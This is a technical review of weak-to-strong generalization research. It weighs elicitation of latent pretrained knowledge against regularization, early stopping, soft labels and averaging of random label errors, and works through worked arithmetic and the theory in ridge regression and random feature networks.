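# Separating Weak-to-Strong Generalization from Regularization and Label-Smoothing Effects

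## Weak-to-strong training and the rival explanations of its gain

Weak-to-strong training means finetuning a capable machine-learning model, the student, on labels from a less capable model, the teacher. Both usually start out as pretrained language models, which have already gone through a long stage of learning to predict text. Finetuning is a later, much shorter stage of training on examples of one particular task. The student usually ends up more accurate than the teacher, even though it trains only on the teacher's answers, many of which are wrong.

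Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study a problem in AI safety, which is that people may have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the task. This was hard to study directly in 2023, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the supervised system. The large model outperformed its supervisor in almost every setting they tried.

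Their explanation was that the large model already had most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and that the labels merely got it to use that knowledge. This is usually called elicitation, and the knowledge is called latent because the model does not show it until someone prompts or finetunes the model. But machine learning has long had ways of training on bad labels without absorbing every error in them, and the OpenAI experiments included some of these. These methods might have produced part of the gain even in a student with no relevant knowledge. The difference matters in practice because knowledge from pretraining should go on helping as students get more capable, whereas a method that cleans up scattered mistakes does little about the mistakes a supervisor makes consistently.

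### The experiment and its score

Each run involves three finetuned models. The teacher is a small pretrained model finetuned on correct labels for one part of a dataset. It then labels another part, and these predictions are the weak labels. The teacher labels examples it has not trained on because it can often return memorized answers for its training examples, so its labels there would overstate its accuracy. The student is a larger pretrained model finetuned on the weak labels. The third model is a fresh copy of the larger pretrained model, finetuned on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how accurate the student could be with correct labels.

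The standard score compares the three accuracies. It is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (strong ceiling − teacher accuracy)

If the teacher gets 70% of the test questions right, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. PGR is adequate for a first look, but it becomes erratic when the teacher and ceiling accuracies are close together.

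Burns and colleagues ran this with models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They used 22 standard natural language processing (NLP) datasets, all recast as yes-or-no questions with roughly balanced classes, so guessing scores about 50%. They also used chess puzzles, where the model must give the best first move, and reward modeling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred.

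With plain finetuning on weak labels, the NLP students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the teacher was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. PGR rose with student size in NLP but fell in chess, where students recovered more than 40% only when teacher and student were close in size, and almost nothing when the teacher was one of the smallest models. In reward modeling, students recovered roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

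The research group EleutherAI replicated the basic effect outside OpenAI, using open models: a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. It found a positive PGR on 21 of 25 NLP datasets. On the other four, all the models were nearly perfect, so there was no gap to recover.

The 2023 figures are no longer the best on record. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic spent a week tuning four earlier methods by hand on a dataset of chat preferences and got a best PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents, given the same two models and the same data, then found a method that reached 0.97. The score evidently depends a great deal on how the student is trained, which is a reason to look closely at how the 2023 students were trained.

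### The regularizers already in the recipe

Regularization is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training labels exactly.

A hard label is a single class, such as "yes" or a particular chess move. A soft label gives a probability for each class, such as 70% yes and 30% no. Classifiers usually train by minimizing cross-entropy, which for one example is −Σ q(c) log p(c), where q(c) and p(c) are the probabilities that the label and the model give to class c, and the sum runs over the classes. The loss is smallest when p equals q, so a hard "yes" keeps pushing the model toward 100%, while a soft label of 70% pushes it back down if it overshoots. With that soft label, the loss is 0.61 for a prediction of 70% and 1.39 for a prediction of 99% (in natural logarithms). With a hard "yes", the loss for the 99% prediction is only 0.01. Soft labels therefore keep the student from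 giving a very high probability to an answer when the teacher gave it only a moderate one.

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Early stopping means ending training before the model has fully fitted the labels, or choosing a version of the model saved before that point. The three settings differed in all of these respects.

| Setting | Weak labels | Epochs | Early stopping | PGR with plain finetuning |
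|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP tasks | Soft | 2 | Yes, on accuracy against held-out weak labels | From over 20% to over 50% |
| Chess puzzles | Hard (the teacher's most likely move) | 5 | No | Near 0 to above 40% |
| Reward modeling | Soft | 1 | No | About 10% |

The chess row is the most useful because its students trained on hard labels for five epochs, without early stopping, and still beat their teachers when the two were close in size. So the chess gain needs neither soft labels nor early stopping, two of the most obvious explanations. Regularization in general could still play a part, since 50,000 puzzles is a finite amount of data and five passes may not be enough to fit every wrong move.

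Chess also provides mixed evidence for the elicitation explanation. The pretraining data contained chess games by players rated 1800 or higher, so the students had plenty to draw on. But some students with much weaker teachers did worse on the puzzles than a model of the same size with no finetuning, so training on those teachers' labels didn't bring out everything the model could already do.

Reward modeling used soft labels and a single epoch, both of which should limit the copying of errors, yet it had the smallest gain. Those two choices therefore don't guarantee a large gain. Comparing rows doesn't justify a stronger conclusion, because the task, the data and the teachers' mistakes all change along with the training setup.

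The NLP experiments had the best results, but they combined soft labels, a short training run and early stopping, so they don't separate the effects of the three. The EleutherAI replication doesn't either. Its students also trained on soft labels with early stopping, and its default recipe limited finetuning to low-rank weight changes and added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers.

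### What could produce a gain

On the elicitation reading, the weak supervisor only has to "elicit what the strong model already knows", as Burns and colleagues put it. A model that can write complicated code presumably has some internal representation of whether a piece of code does what the user asked, and finetuning on rough labels may be enough to draw it out.

Awano and Suzuki (2026) formalize this idea in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their student is a small neural network whose pretraining has narrowed the search for a task's key feature to a low-dimensional subspace but has not found the feature. They prove that training on a specialized teacher's outputs then finds it, and that the number of examples required depends on the dimension of the subspace, not the much larger dimension of the input. This shows that elicitation can work, but not that it occurred in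 the OpenAI experiments, because the theorem assumes the student's prior knowledge.

The rival causes need no such assumption. Perhaps the simplest is that random errors average out. Random errors can't be predicted from the input, unlike systematic errors, such as when a teacher always labels sarcasm as praise. Suppose a teacher errs at random on 30% of a large group of similar questions. The student can't distinguish the wrong labels from the right ones, so the best it can do under cross-entropy is to give the right answer 70% probability on every question. Its top answer is then always right, so it reaches perfect accuracy from labels that were 70% accurate, without any prior knowledge of the task. Systematic errors don't average out, because a student that learns the labels well learns those errors too.

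The distinction between random and predictable errors is less clear for real teachers. A finetuned model with fixed weights is a fixed function of its input, so in principle all its errors are predictable. Whether an error is random in practice depends on which patterns the student can learn from a limited number of examples. Burns and colleagues similarly say that a teacher's errors have to be considered in relation to a particular student, and their experiments with artificial label errors support this.

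Early stopping can produce a gain if students fit the correct labels sooner than the wrong ones. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes small image-type networks in which the student has no pretraining. It finds that when data are plentiful, the student corrects labels early in training, and further training can then make it worse. When data are scarce, the gain comes from benign overfitting, in which the student fits its noisy training labels and still does well on new inputs. Whether a student "copies" the teacher therefore depends on whether it repeats the teacher's errors on new questions, and memorizing some bad training labels does not always lead to that.

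Soft labels might help for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. They limit the student's confidence on all examples, much like label smoothing, which mixes each hard label with a uniform distribution over the classes. They may also carry information about which labels are unreliable, because a teacher that gives an answer only 55% probability is often wrong, and its soft label trains the student less strongly toward that answer.

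Finally, weight penalties add a term to the loss that grows with the size of the model's weights, which discourages the model from fitting every odd label. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that in ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on squared weights) a student can achieve a lower test error than its teacher by making up for a teacher penalty that was too small. They also show that a student can outperform its teacher because its penalty suits the target better. But in another model they study, the student's gain comes from its broader pretraining, which supplies features that are too hard for the teacher to capture.

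Theory alone won't settle whether the gain depends on pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the theoretical literature into work where the gain depends on pretraining and work where early stopping, benign overfitting or regularization produces it without pretraining. They see no contradiction between the two, and hold that pretraining is necessary for the gain in large language models. They may well be right, but their claim is about actual language models, and proofs that a gain is possible without pretraining neither support nor refute it.

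### Two questions, and some arithmetic

To explain why the student beats its teacher, we need to know both what keeps the student from copying the teacher's errors and what supplies the right answers in their place. An explanation can account well for one without addressing the other.

In chess, a student that avoids copying a bad move must still find a good one among dozens of others, most of them also bad. On a yes-or-no task, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, but the student can also change answers the teacher got right. To beat the teacher, it must disagree mostly where the teacher is wrong. Random copying errors don't achieve this when the teacher is right more often than wrong, because they change more right answers than wrong ones. For example, if the teacher is 70% accurate and the student flips a random fifth of its answers, the student keeps 56 of the teacher's 70 percentage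 points, gains 6 of the other 30, and finishes at 62%.

Agreement is the share of test inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer. A student can be more accurate than its teacher and still agree with it on most inputs. Suppose again that the teacher is right on 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and that the student agrees with it on 92% of those 700 and on 60% of the 300 that the teacher got wrong. The student then agrees with the teacher on 824 questions and is right on 764.

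- Where the teacher is right, the student gives the same answer 644 times and throws away 56 correct answers.
- Where the teacher is wrong, the student repeats the error 180 times and corrects it 120 times.

The student agrees with the teacher on 644 + 180 = 824 out of 1,000, or 82.4%, and is correct on 644 + 120 = 764, or 76.4%. It agrees with the teacher more often than the teacher is right and copies most of the teacher's mistakes, yet its accuracy is 6.4 points higher. With a ceiling of 90%, that would be a PGR of 0.32.

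The same calculation applies to any yes-or-no task. If the teacher's accuracy is a, and the student agrees with it at rate r where the teacher is right and rate w where it is wrong, the student's accuracy exceeds the teacher's by (1 − a)(1 − w) − a(1 − r). To beat a 70% accurate teacher, the student's disagreement rate must be more than 7/3 times as high on the teacher's errors as on its correct answers. In the example, it is five times as high.

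Burns and colleagues report roughly this pattern for plain finetuning. Student-teacher agreement was consistently high and often exceeded the teacher's accuracy, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the teacher's errors. Larger students agreed with those errors less than smaller ones did, even without early stopping. Since larger models have more capacity to imitate, a lack of capacity can't explain the lower agreement. Either the errors were harder for the larger students to learn or the right answers were easier, and better pretraining is the natural candidate for the cause.

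When the teacher's random errors average out, the student's right answers come from the correct labels the teacher gave to similar questions. They could also come from the student's architecture, if such a network easily learns the true pattern, or from pretraining. Of these sources, only pretraining counts as elicitation.

One method that the AI agents found in the experiments of Wen and colleagues treats the two questions separately. To deal with the copying, it estimates how reliable each weak label is. Where a label looks unreliable, it relies on the answer the student would have given before any finetuning. On the small models, this method reached a PGR of 0.78. When the researchers tried it on a production model, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute the failure to the second step. The preferences they could elicit from the base model were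 too weak to correct many labels, possibly because their way of eliciting them was too crude.

### Why regularization can be elicitation

Regularization can be a way of eliciting what a model already knows, so evidence for one explanation is not evidence against the other. Regularization always favors some answers over others, and in a pretrained model the favored answers may well be the ones it learned in pretraining. Finetuning starts from the pretrained weights, so the student stays close to the pretrained model if training is short or a penalty keeps the weights near their starting point. Burns and colleagues describe the aim of their extra loss term as "regularization towards what the strong pretrained model already internally knows".

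EleutherAI describes the idea in Bayesian terms. The regularizer acts as a prior, meaning a preference among possible rules that the student has before it is trained on any labels. The weak labels are better evidence for the teacher's flawed rule than for the true one, because the flawed rule generated them. The student can still learn the true rule if its prior favors that rule strongly enough.

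In a toy example, a student trained on 1,000 weak labels, 300 of them wrong, can learn either the teacher's rule or the true rule. The teacher's rule matches every label, and the true rule misses 300. If each label is assumed to have a 30% chance of being wrong, each miss multiplies the odds against the true rule by 0.7/0.3, and the 300 misses add up to log-odds of about 254 in favor of the teacher's rule. The student copies the teacher unless pretraining favors the true rule by more than that. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, pretraining would have to favor the true rule by ten times as much, but its actual preference for that rule is unchanged.

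The toy version simplifies finetuning to a choice between two rules, but it does explain a seemingly paradoxical remark by Burns and colleagues that, with unlimited training data, fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. It also shows how regularization by stopping early or penalizing weight changes reduces the labels' influence, so that the prior decides more of the cases. If the prior comes from pretraining and happens to be right, the regularizer elicits knowledge the student already had. The same regularizer would leave a student with an empty prior closer to knowing nothing.

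*Weak to strong generalization* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, offers an explanation that needs no such prior. In this account, the student cannot represent the teacher's exact mixture of right and wrong labels, so it learns the intended rule, which fits the labels best among the rules it can represent. The post acknowledges that this probably understates the role of gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a network's weights. This caveat matters because a large student may be able to represent the teacher's errors and still not learn them in the training it gets.

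A regularizer can work through latent knowledge, so the gain could depend on that knowledge even if it vanishes without early stopping. The useful comparison is with a student that lacks the knowledge. The generic regularization effect is the part of the gain that would appear even if the student had no latent knowledge of the task, with the architecture, weak labels and training recipe unchanged. If a pretrained student gains 10 points over its teacher and an otherwise identical student without that knowledge would gain 4, the generic effect is 4 points. The other 6 depend on what pretraining supplied, even if they appear only with a regularizer.

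No one can build a control model that matches the strong student in everything except task knowledge. A language model with random weights lacks that knowledge, but it also can't read the question, so it may fail even with correct labels and make generic effects such as regularization look smaller than they are. Another control is a student the same size as its teacher, and no stronger, trained on the teacher's labels. Any gain it makes can't come from knowledge that only a stronger model has. But this student was also pretrained, so some of its gain may come from knowledge that finetuning failed to bring out in the teacher.

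## What simple models prove about gains without prior knowledge

In a simple mathematical model, unlike a real language model, the student can start with no knowledge of the task, and researchers can calculate its errors exactly. Some of these students provably beat their teachers, so beating the teacher is not by itself evidence that a student had prior knowledge of the task.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

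Suppose the task is to estimate a single number whose true value is 1. The teacher has one measurement, equal to the true value plus random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. It reports this measurement unchanged, so its expected squared error is 1. The student sees only the teacher's number and halves it.

Halving the teacher's estimate cuts the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.25. It also moves the average estimate from 1 to 0.5, which adds a squared error of 0.5² = 0.25. The student's expected squared error is therefore 0.5, half the teacher's.

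More generally, multiplying the measurement by c gives an expected error of (1 − c)² + c², which is smallest at c = 1/2. A teacher that had already halved its measurement would have an error of 0.5, and a student that halved it again would have an error of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. Once the teacher has shrunk its estimate by the best amount, further shrinking only hurts. (Repeated self-distillation, where each student teaches the next, can overshoot in the same way.)

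Halving assumes that the true value is fairly small compared with the noise. If the true value were 3, the halved estimate would have an error of 1.5² + 0.25 = 2.5, against the teacher's 1. But a general preference for small numbers is a very weak prior, and calling it latent knowledge of the task would be a stretch.

The teacher must be well regularized before the student's gain can be interpreted. Otherwise the student may only be correcting errors that the teacher's own training should have prevented. One check is to tune the teacher's penalty or stopping point on correct held-out labels, then test whether the student still outperforms it.

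### Three ways to win at regression

Moniri and Hassani study the same effect in ridge regression with many dimensions. The teacher fits noisy labeled examples, the student fits the teacher's predictions on fresh inputs, and each has its own penalty strength. As in the shrinkage example, a student with unlimited inputs learns the teacher's weights divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the student's penalty strength.

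In their setting, the best penalty for the teacher is σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, d the number of dimensions and n the number of labeled examples. With 500 dimensions, 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.25. They prove that if the teacher's penalty is at or above this optimum, no ordinary ridge student can beat the teacher.

If the teacher's penalty is too small, the student can achieve a lower error than the teacher. When the student has more inputs than dimensions, any sufficiently small penalty of its own achieves this. When it has fewer, it loses some of the teacher's information, and its error can be lower only if the noise and the teacher's penalty meet an extra condition and its own penalty falls in an intermediate range.

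This first mechanism keeps the student from copying all of the teacher's errors, but everything the student gets right was already in the teacher's weights, mixed with noise.

In Moniri and Hassani's second mechanism, the student can outperform even a teacher with the optimal penalty. The student's penalty is light along one favored direction and heavier along the others. A number ζ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the favored direction lines up with the true one. Compared with ordinary ridge regression at the same penalty strengths, favoring this direction lowers the student's error by ζ² times a nonnegative quantity. Moniri and Hassani ran simulations with an optimally regularized teacher and ζ values of 0, 0.68, 0.89 and 0.98. The student outperformed the teacher at some penalties when alignment was high enough, but at none when it was low.

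The second mechanism bears on both of the report's questions because the penalty suppresses the teacher's errors in most directions, and the favored direction helps the student find the right answer. Moniri and Hassani mention two possible sources of that direction, an architecture suited to the task and better pretraining, but their formula is the same for both. If the source is pretraining, the favored direction is a form of latent knowledge, even though it appears in the mathematics as a penalty.

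The third mechanism assumes that the student has prior knowledge. The correct labels are the sum of an easy component and a hard one. Moniri and Hassani compare this to holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language, where vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the language, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but carries over from other tasks. The teacher starts from random weights and learns only the easy component in one step of gradient descent. The student already has the hard component from pretraining and learns the easy one in one step on the teacher's labels.

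In this setting, pretraining supplies the right answers that the teacher could not learn. The theorem shows that the student's weights line up with both components, but it doesn't prove that the student performs better, because it doesn't bound the student's test error. Moniri and Hassani also warn that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard component, so here a short training run protects latent knowledge.

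Yao and colleagues classify this work as theory in which the gain does not require pretraining. That classification is right for the first mechanism, debatable for the second and wrong for the third.

Tuning the penalties does not remove every generic regularization effect, because a student can be regularized without a penalty. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give teacher and student the same linear model and training rule, with no penalty or early stopping. The student fits the teacher's labels exactly on m fresh inputs. When m is smaller than the number of weights, many solutions fit equally well, and training produces the one with the smallest weights. The student's weights are then the teacher's weights minus the part that does not affect predictions on those m inputs.

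Implicit regularization can remove more noise than signal from what the student learns. Zeinalpour and Najafi analyze this effect for inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. The student gets too little signal if the number of teacher-labeled examples, m, is too small, and it inherits the teacher's noise if m is too large. Depending on the noise and on how unevenly the inputs vary, the student may outperform the teacher in one intermediate range of m, in two separate ranges, or at every m below the number of weights. A student can therefore benefit from regularization even when its training includes no explicit regularizer.

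The student can even be the more limited of the two models. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a linear regression student trained for fewer steps than its teacher can filter out some of the teacher's noise and outperform the teacher.

### Random features and when to stop

A random feature network has two layers. The first layer computes random functions of the input and never changes. Training adjusts only the weights that the second layer uses to add these functions together. A network with more units can combine more functions and represent more complicated patterns. If the second layer starts at zero, the network contains no information about the task before training.

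*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses random feature networks for both teacher and student. The teacher has few units but trains on unlimited correct labels, so its errors come only from its small size. The student has far more units and trains only on the teacher's predictions. For networks of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, the paper proves that the student's error can fall to roughly the teacher's error raised to the power 1.49. In a linear version, it can fall to roughly the square of the teacher's error. Because these errors are below 1, raising them to either power makes them smaller.

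This result requires early stopping. The student is large enough to represent the teacher's function, including its errors, and would reproduce that function given unlimited data and training time.

Stopping early helps because a very wide network learns different patterns at different speeds. After training for time t, the student has reproduced a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of each pattern in the teacher's output, where ψ is the learning speed for that pattern. The student generally learns slowly varying patterns faster than rapidly varying ones.

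For example, suppose the correct function is a single pattern of size 1, which the student learns at speed 1, and the teacher's squared error is 0.10. Because the teacher is the best fit its few units allow, its output contains 0.9 of the correct pattern plus an unwanted remainder with a squared size of 0.09. (The missing tenth of the pattern contributes the other 0.1² = 0.01 of the error.) Suppose also that the student learns the patterns in the remainder a hundred times more slowly.

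| Training time | Error from missing part of the correct pattern | Error copied from the teacher | Student's total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.000 | 0.186 |
| 8 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

The best student has about a ninth of the teacher's error. If it were trained on correct labels, its error would eventually reach zero, so a PGR computed from squared errors instead of accuracies would be about 0.9, which is very high for a student with no prior knowledge of the task.

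The student relies on an inductive bias, a tendency to favor some functions over others, rather than on prior knowledge. This bias helps only if it suits the task. If the student in the example learned the correct pattern slowly and the teacher's unwanted remainder quickly, its error at time 8 would be 0.96, and it would not beat the teacher at any stopping time.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) sharpens the result for ReLU networks. It studies inputs on a high-dimensional sphere, where functions are sums of patterns of increasing degree, much as a sound is a sum of frequencies. If the correct function has a single degree and the teacher is wide enough to learn it, a student that stops training at the right time has the square of the teacher's error, up to a constant factor. No stopping time gives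 an exponent above two.

The example shows where this limit comes from. The student can only pass on or scale down what is in the teacher's output, so it can't restore the tenth of the correct pattern that the teacher missed, and its error can't fall below 0.1² = 0.01. Medvedev and colleagues had earlier proved a general lower bound of three-quarters of the teacher's squared error, for correct functions scaled to size 1. They note that it does not apply to finetuning from a pretrained start. A student that already has part of the correct function could fall below the bound, so in this simple setting, doing so would be evidence of prior knowledge. However, the bound applies to random feature networks and gives no threshold for a finetuned language model.

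The gain also depends on when training stops. In Oliveira and Paquette's analysis, a student that stops before it has learned the correct pattern does badly, however good its teacher is. There is then a window in which it clearly beats the teacher, by the full square at first and by less later on. The window closes when the student starts learning patterns near the limit of the teacher's capacity, because most of the teacher's error is there. (Oh and colleagues also find a dependence on timing, in nonlinear networks.)

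When the student has more than one pattern to learn, there may be no ideal time to stop training. Oliveira and Paquette consider a function that is mostly of degree two, with a tiny part of degree four. A teacher with d⁵ units, where d is the input dimension, can learn both parts. But by the time the student has learned the degree-four part, it has also copied some of the teacher's error, so its own error is at best the teacher's error to the power 5/3. In another example, the teacher has only d³ units and can't learn the degree-four part, so the student can't recover it either. If that part is large enough to dominate the teacher's error, no stopping time improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor.

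The ReLU theorems assume without proof that the random networks behave like a simpler Gaussian version, but the paper's simulations match the formulas closely.

A ridge penalty also works as a regularizer in these networks, as early stopping does. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* finds that, with this penalty, training on a teacher's labels can improve the scaling law of the test error, which is the rate at which the error falls as resources grow.

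### What misfit measures

In all of these models, the student gains by failing to copy part of what the teacher produces. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that, under certain conditions, the student improves on the teacher by at least the misfit, which they define as the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's.

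Write g for the correct function, w for the teacher's and s for the student's, and let D(a, b) be the average squared difference between two functions a and b. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set.
- The correct function g is in the set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher's.

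Start by expanding the teacher's error around the student's function, with E standing for the average over inputs:

D(w, g) = D(s, g) + D(s, w) + 2E[(g − s)(s − w)]

Now move the student's function a small fraction t of the way toward the correct one. The new function is still in the set, because the set is convex. Its distance from the teacher's function is

D(s, w) + 2tE[(g − s)(s − w)] + t²D(s, g)

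This can't be smaller than D(s, w), since s was already the closest function in the set. Subtracting D(s, w), dividing by t and letting t go to zero shows that E[(g − s)(s − w)] is at least zero. Putting this back into the first equation gives

D(s, g) ≤ D(w, g) − D(s, w)

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22.

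Often the student keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only a final linear layer. In that case the set has no edges, so the student's function can move directly away from the correct one as well as toward it. By the same argument, the average is then exactly zero and the student's error is exactly 0.22. The student leaves out the 0.08 it cannot represent and copies the remaining 0.22.

The result weakens when the assumptions fail. If the closest function in the student's set has an error of ε, the bound has an extra term of order √ε, and limited data adds further terms. Even when ε is only 0.01, √ε is 0.1, which is more than the whole misfit in the example.

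Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit in experiments on synthetic data and on predicting properties of molecules, though the match was looser in some of the molecular results. On a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, they trained a strong model separately on labels from each of eight weak models. The student with the lowest value of teacher error minus misfit was also the most accurate of the eight. But every student's error was 0.04 to 0.17 higher than that value, so the extra terms can matter on real data.

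Misfit measures the size of the gain but not its source. In their synthetic experiments, Charikar and colleagues gave the student good features by pretraining it on related tasks, supplying the correct features directly, or supplying a slightly corrupted copy of them. The gain tracked the misfit each time, and it presumably would for a student whose architecture happened to suit the task.

Misfit alone doesn't determine whether the student improves on its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the model with better features taught the one with worse features, the misfit matched the amount by which the student was worse than its teacher. The same misfit of 0.08 can therefore accompany an improvement or a loss. The theorem guarantees an improvement by assuming, rather than proving, that the correct function is in the student's set. If pretraining helps, it does so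 by making that assumption true.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, drop the assumptions that the set of functions the student can represent is convex and contains the correct function, and instead analyze averages over random training runs. A teacher retrained on a different sample of data would make somewhat different errors, and many of these possible teachers could have led to the same student. Xu and colleagues call the average of those teachers, given the student, the posterior mean teacher. A student that matches this average has a lower expected error than its actual teacher, because averaging removes some of the chance variation between teachers.

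Their inequality has the same form as the earlier one, plus a term that grows with the student's distance from the posterior mean teacher. For squared error, this term is twice the product of the student's root-mean-square error and its root-mean-square distance from that teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.08 and the root-mean-square distance is 0.05, the upper limit on the student's error rises from 0.22 to about 0.27.

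Xu and colleagues also prove, in a ridge regression example, that a sufficiently large student approaches the posterior mean teacher. Its gain approaches B(1 − n/d), where B is the variance of each of the teacher's weights, n is the number of examples the teacher labels and d is the number of teacher weights. With half as many examples as weights, this limit is B/2. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the noise in the teacher's weights grows with their number while the signal stays bounded. In the limit the teacher's predictions are almost pure noise, so a student that ignored them and answered zero to every input would gain the full B.

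Their experiments with GPT-2 and Qwen language models are more informative about real students. They finetuned several teachers on separate parts of the data and averaged their predictions. Students trained on the averages had a lower test loss than students of single teachers, mainly because the results varied less from run to run. Larger students also had a lower loss, but mostly because they had less bias, the error that remains after averaging over runs. Bias made up far more of the loss than this variation did. Averaging away differences between teachers therefore seems to improve these students, but it is probably not the main reason larger students do better. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that theory still lacks a quantitative account of what pretraining contributes.

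### From these models to finetuned language models

Most of these proofs concern squared error, whereas weak-to-strong experiments on language tasks usually measure accuracy. The simplest mechanism, shrinking the teacher's whole output by the same factor, can reduce squared error without improving accuracy. In the shrinkage example, the student halves the teacher's number, which never changes its sign. If the task were to say whether the number is positive, the student would give the same answers as its teacher, and its PGR on accuracy would be zero even though its squared error would halve. To gain accuracy, a student has to shrink some parts of the teacher's output more than others, as the early-stopped student does, so that some answers change.

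*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a student can be nearly perfect when its teacher is barely better than chance, even if the student fits every one of the teacher's labels on the training examples. The student needs many labels, and its features must emphasize the true direction more strongly than the teacher's do. If the two models have identical features, training on the teacher's labels can't turn a near-chance model into a near-perfect one. Wu and Sahai think of the features as coming from pretraining, so this student arguably has prior knowledge.

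The teachers' errors also have different sources. The random feature teachers had unlimited correct labels and erred only because they were small. A language model teacher is finetuned on a limited number of labels and may also have picked up misleading habits in pretraining. If the student picked up the same habits, there is no reason to expect it to learn those errors slowly, and stopping training early may not remove them.

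Many of the proofs also keep the features fixed and train only the last layer. Full finetuning changes the features, and Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains from it than from training a linear layer alone. A theory of fixed features may therefore miss part of the gain, whether it comes from latent knowledge or something else.

Finally, a random feature student starts from zero, so stopping early keeps its predictions close to zero, whereas a finetuned language model stays close to what it learned in pretraining. A language model with random weights would be more like these students, but it would need an inductive bias that suits text. The random feature proofs rely on the network learning the correct function quickly, and they give no reason to think this holds for a randomly initialized language model learning to judge the sentiment of a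 review.

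## Averaging out the teacher's random errors

A student can most easily avoid copying mistakes that follow no pattern. Suppose someone takes the correct labels for a yes-or-no task and flips each one with probability ρ, regardless of the question. For a given question, let η be the probability that the correct answer is yes, which is close to 0 or 1 unless the question is ambiguous. After the flips, the label is yes with probability

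(1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η

If ρ is below one half, this probability is above one half exactly when η is. So on every question, the best guess for the noisy label is also the best guess for the correct one. A classifier that gets a share e of the questions wrong disagrees with a share ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e of the noisy labels. At a flip rate of 30%, a perfect classifier disagrees with 30% of the labels, and one that is wrong on 10% of the questions disagrees with 34%. A student therefore learns the right answers if it fits the noisy labels as well as any general rule can, without memorizing individual flips.

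Random flips at rate ρ multiply the measured difference between a good classifier and a bad one by 1 − 2ρ, so the number of labels needed to detect it grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The student needs about six times as many labels at a flip rate of 30%, and about a hundred times as many at 45%.

The student benefits only if it pools labels from similar questions. Suppose it answers each question by a majority vote over the labels of 11 neighbors, all with the same correct answer. If the teacher labels each neighbor correctly with probability 0.7, independently of the others, the vote is right 92% of the time. Now suppose the teacher's errors cover whole neighborhoods, so that it gets all 11 labels right in 70% of neighborhoods and all 11 wrong in the rest. The teacher is still 70% accurate, but the vote is now right only 70% of the time, and adding more neighbors doesn't help.

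Real teachers probably fall in between. A teacher that mislabels every example in 20% of neighborhoods, and one in eight at random elsewhere, is also 70% accurate. The vote is right about 80% of the time, because it removes nearly all the random errors but can't correct the neighborhoods that are entirely mislabeled.

### Changing the errors but not the error rate

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong on different examples. Their first experiment used SciQ, a dataset of science exam questions. The teachers and students were linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a network's frozen internal features. All the features came from one mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family. Each teacher used only the first k features and its student used more, so the student could copy the teacher perfectly by giving the extra features zero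 weight. The teachers trained on 10,000 examples and produced hard labels for another 13,000.

With these easily copied errors, the students were barely more accurate than their teachers. They agreed with their teachers much more often than the teachers were right. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a light penalty on their weights.

The researchers then replaced the teachers' labels with correct labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the teachers' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were substantially more accurate than the labels themselves.

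The third version mixed the two kinds of error. The researchers took the labels from the teacher with 300 features and flipped various numbers of them at random. A student with all the features was about as accurate as the teacher's original labels. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the neighbor vote does.

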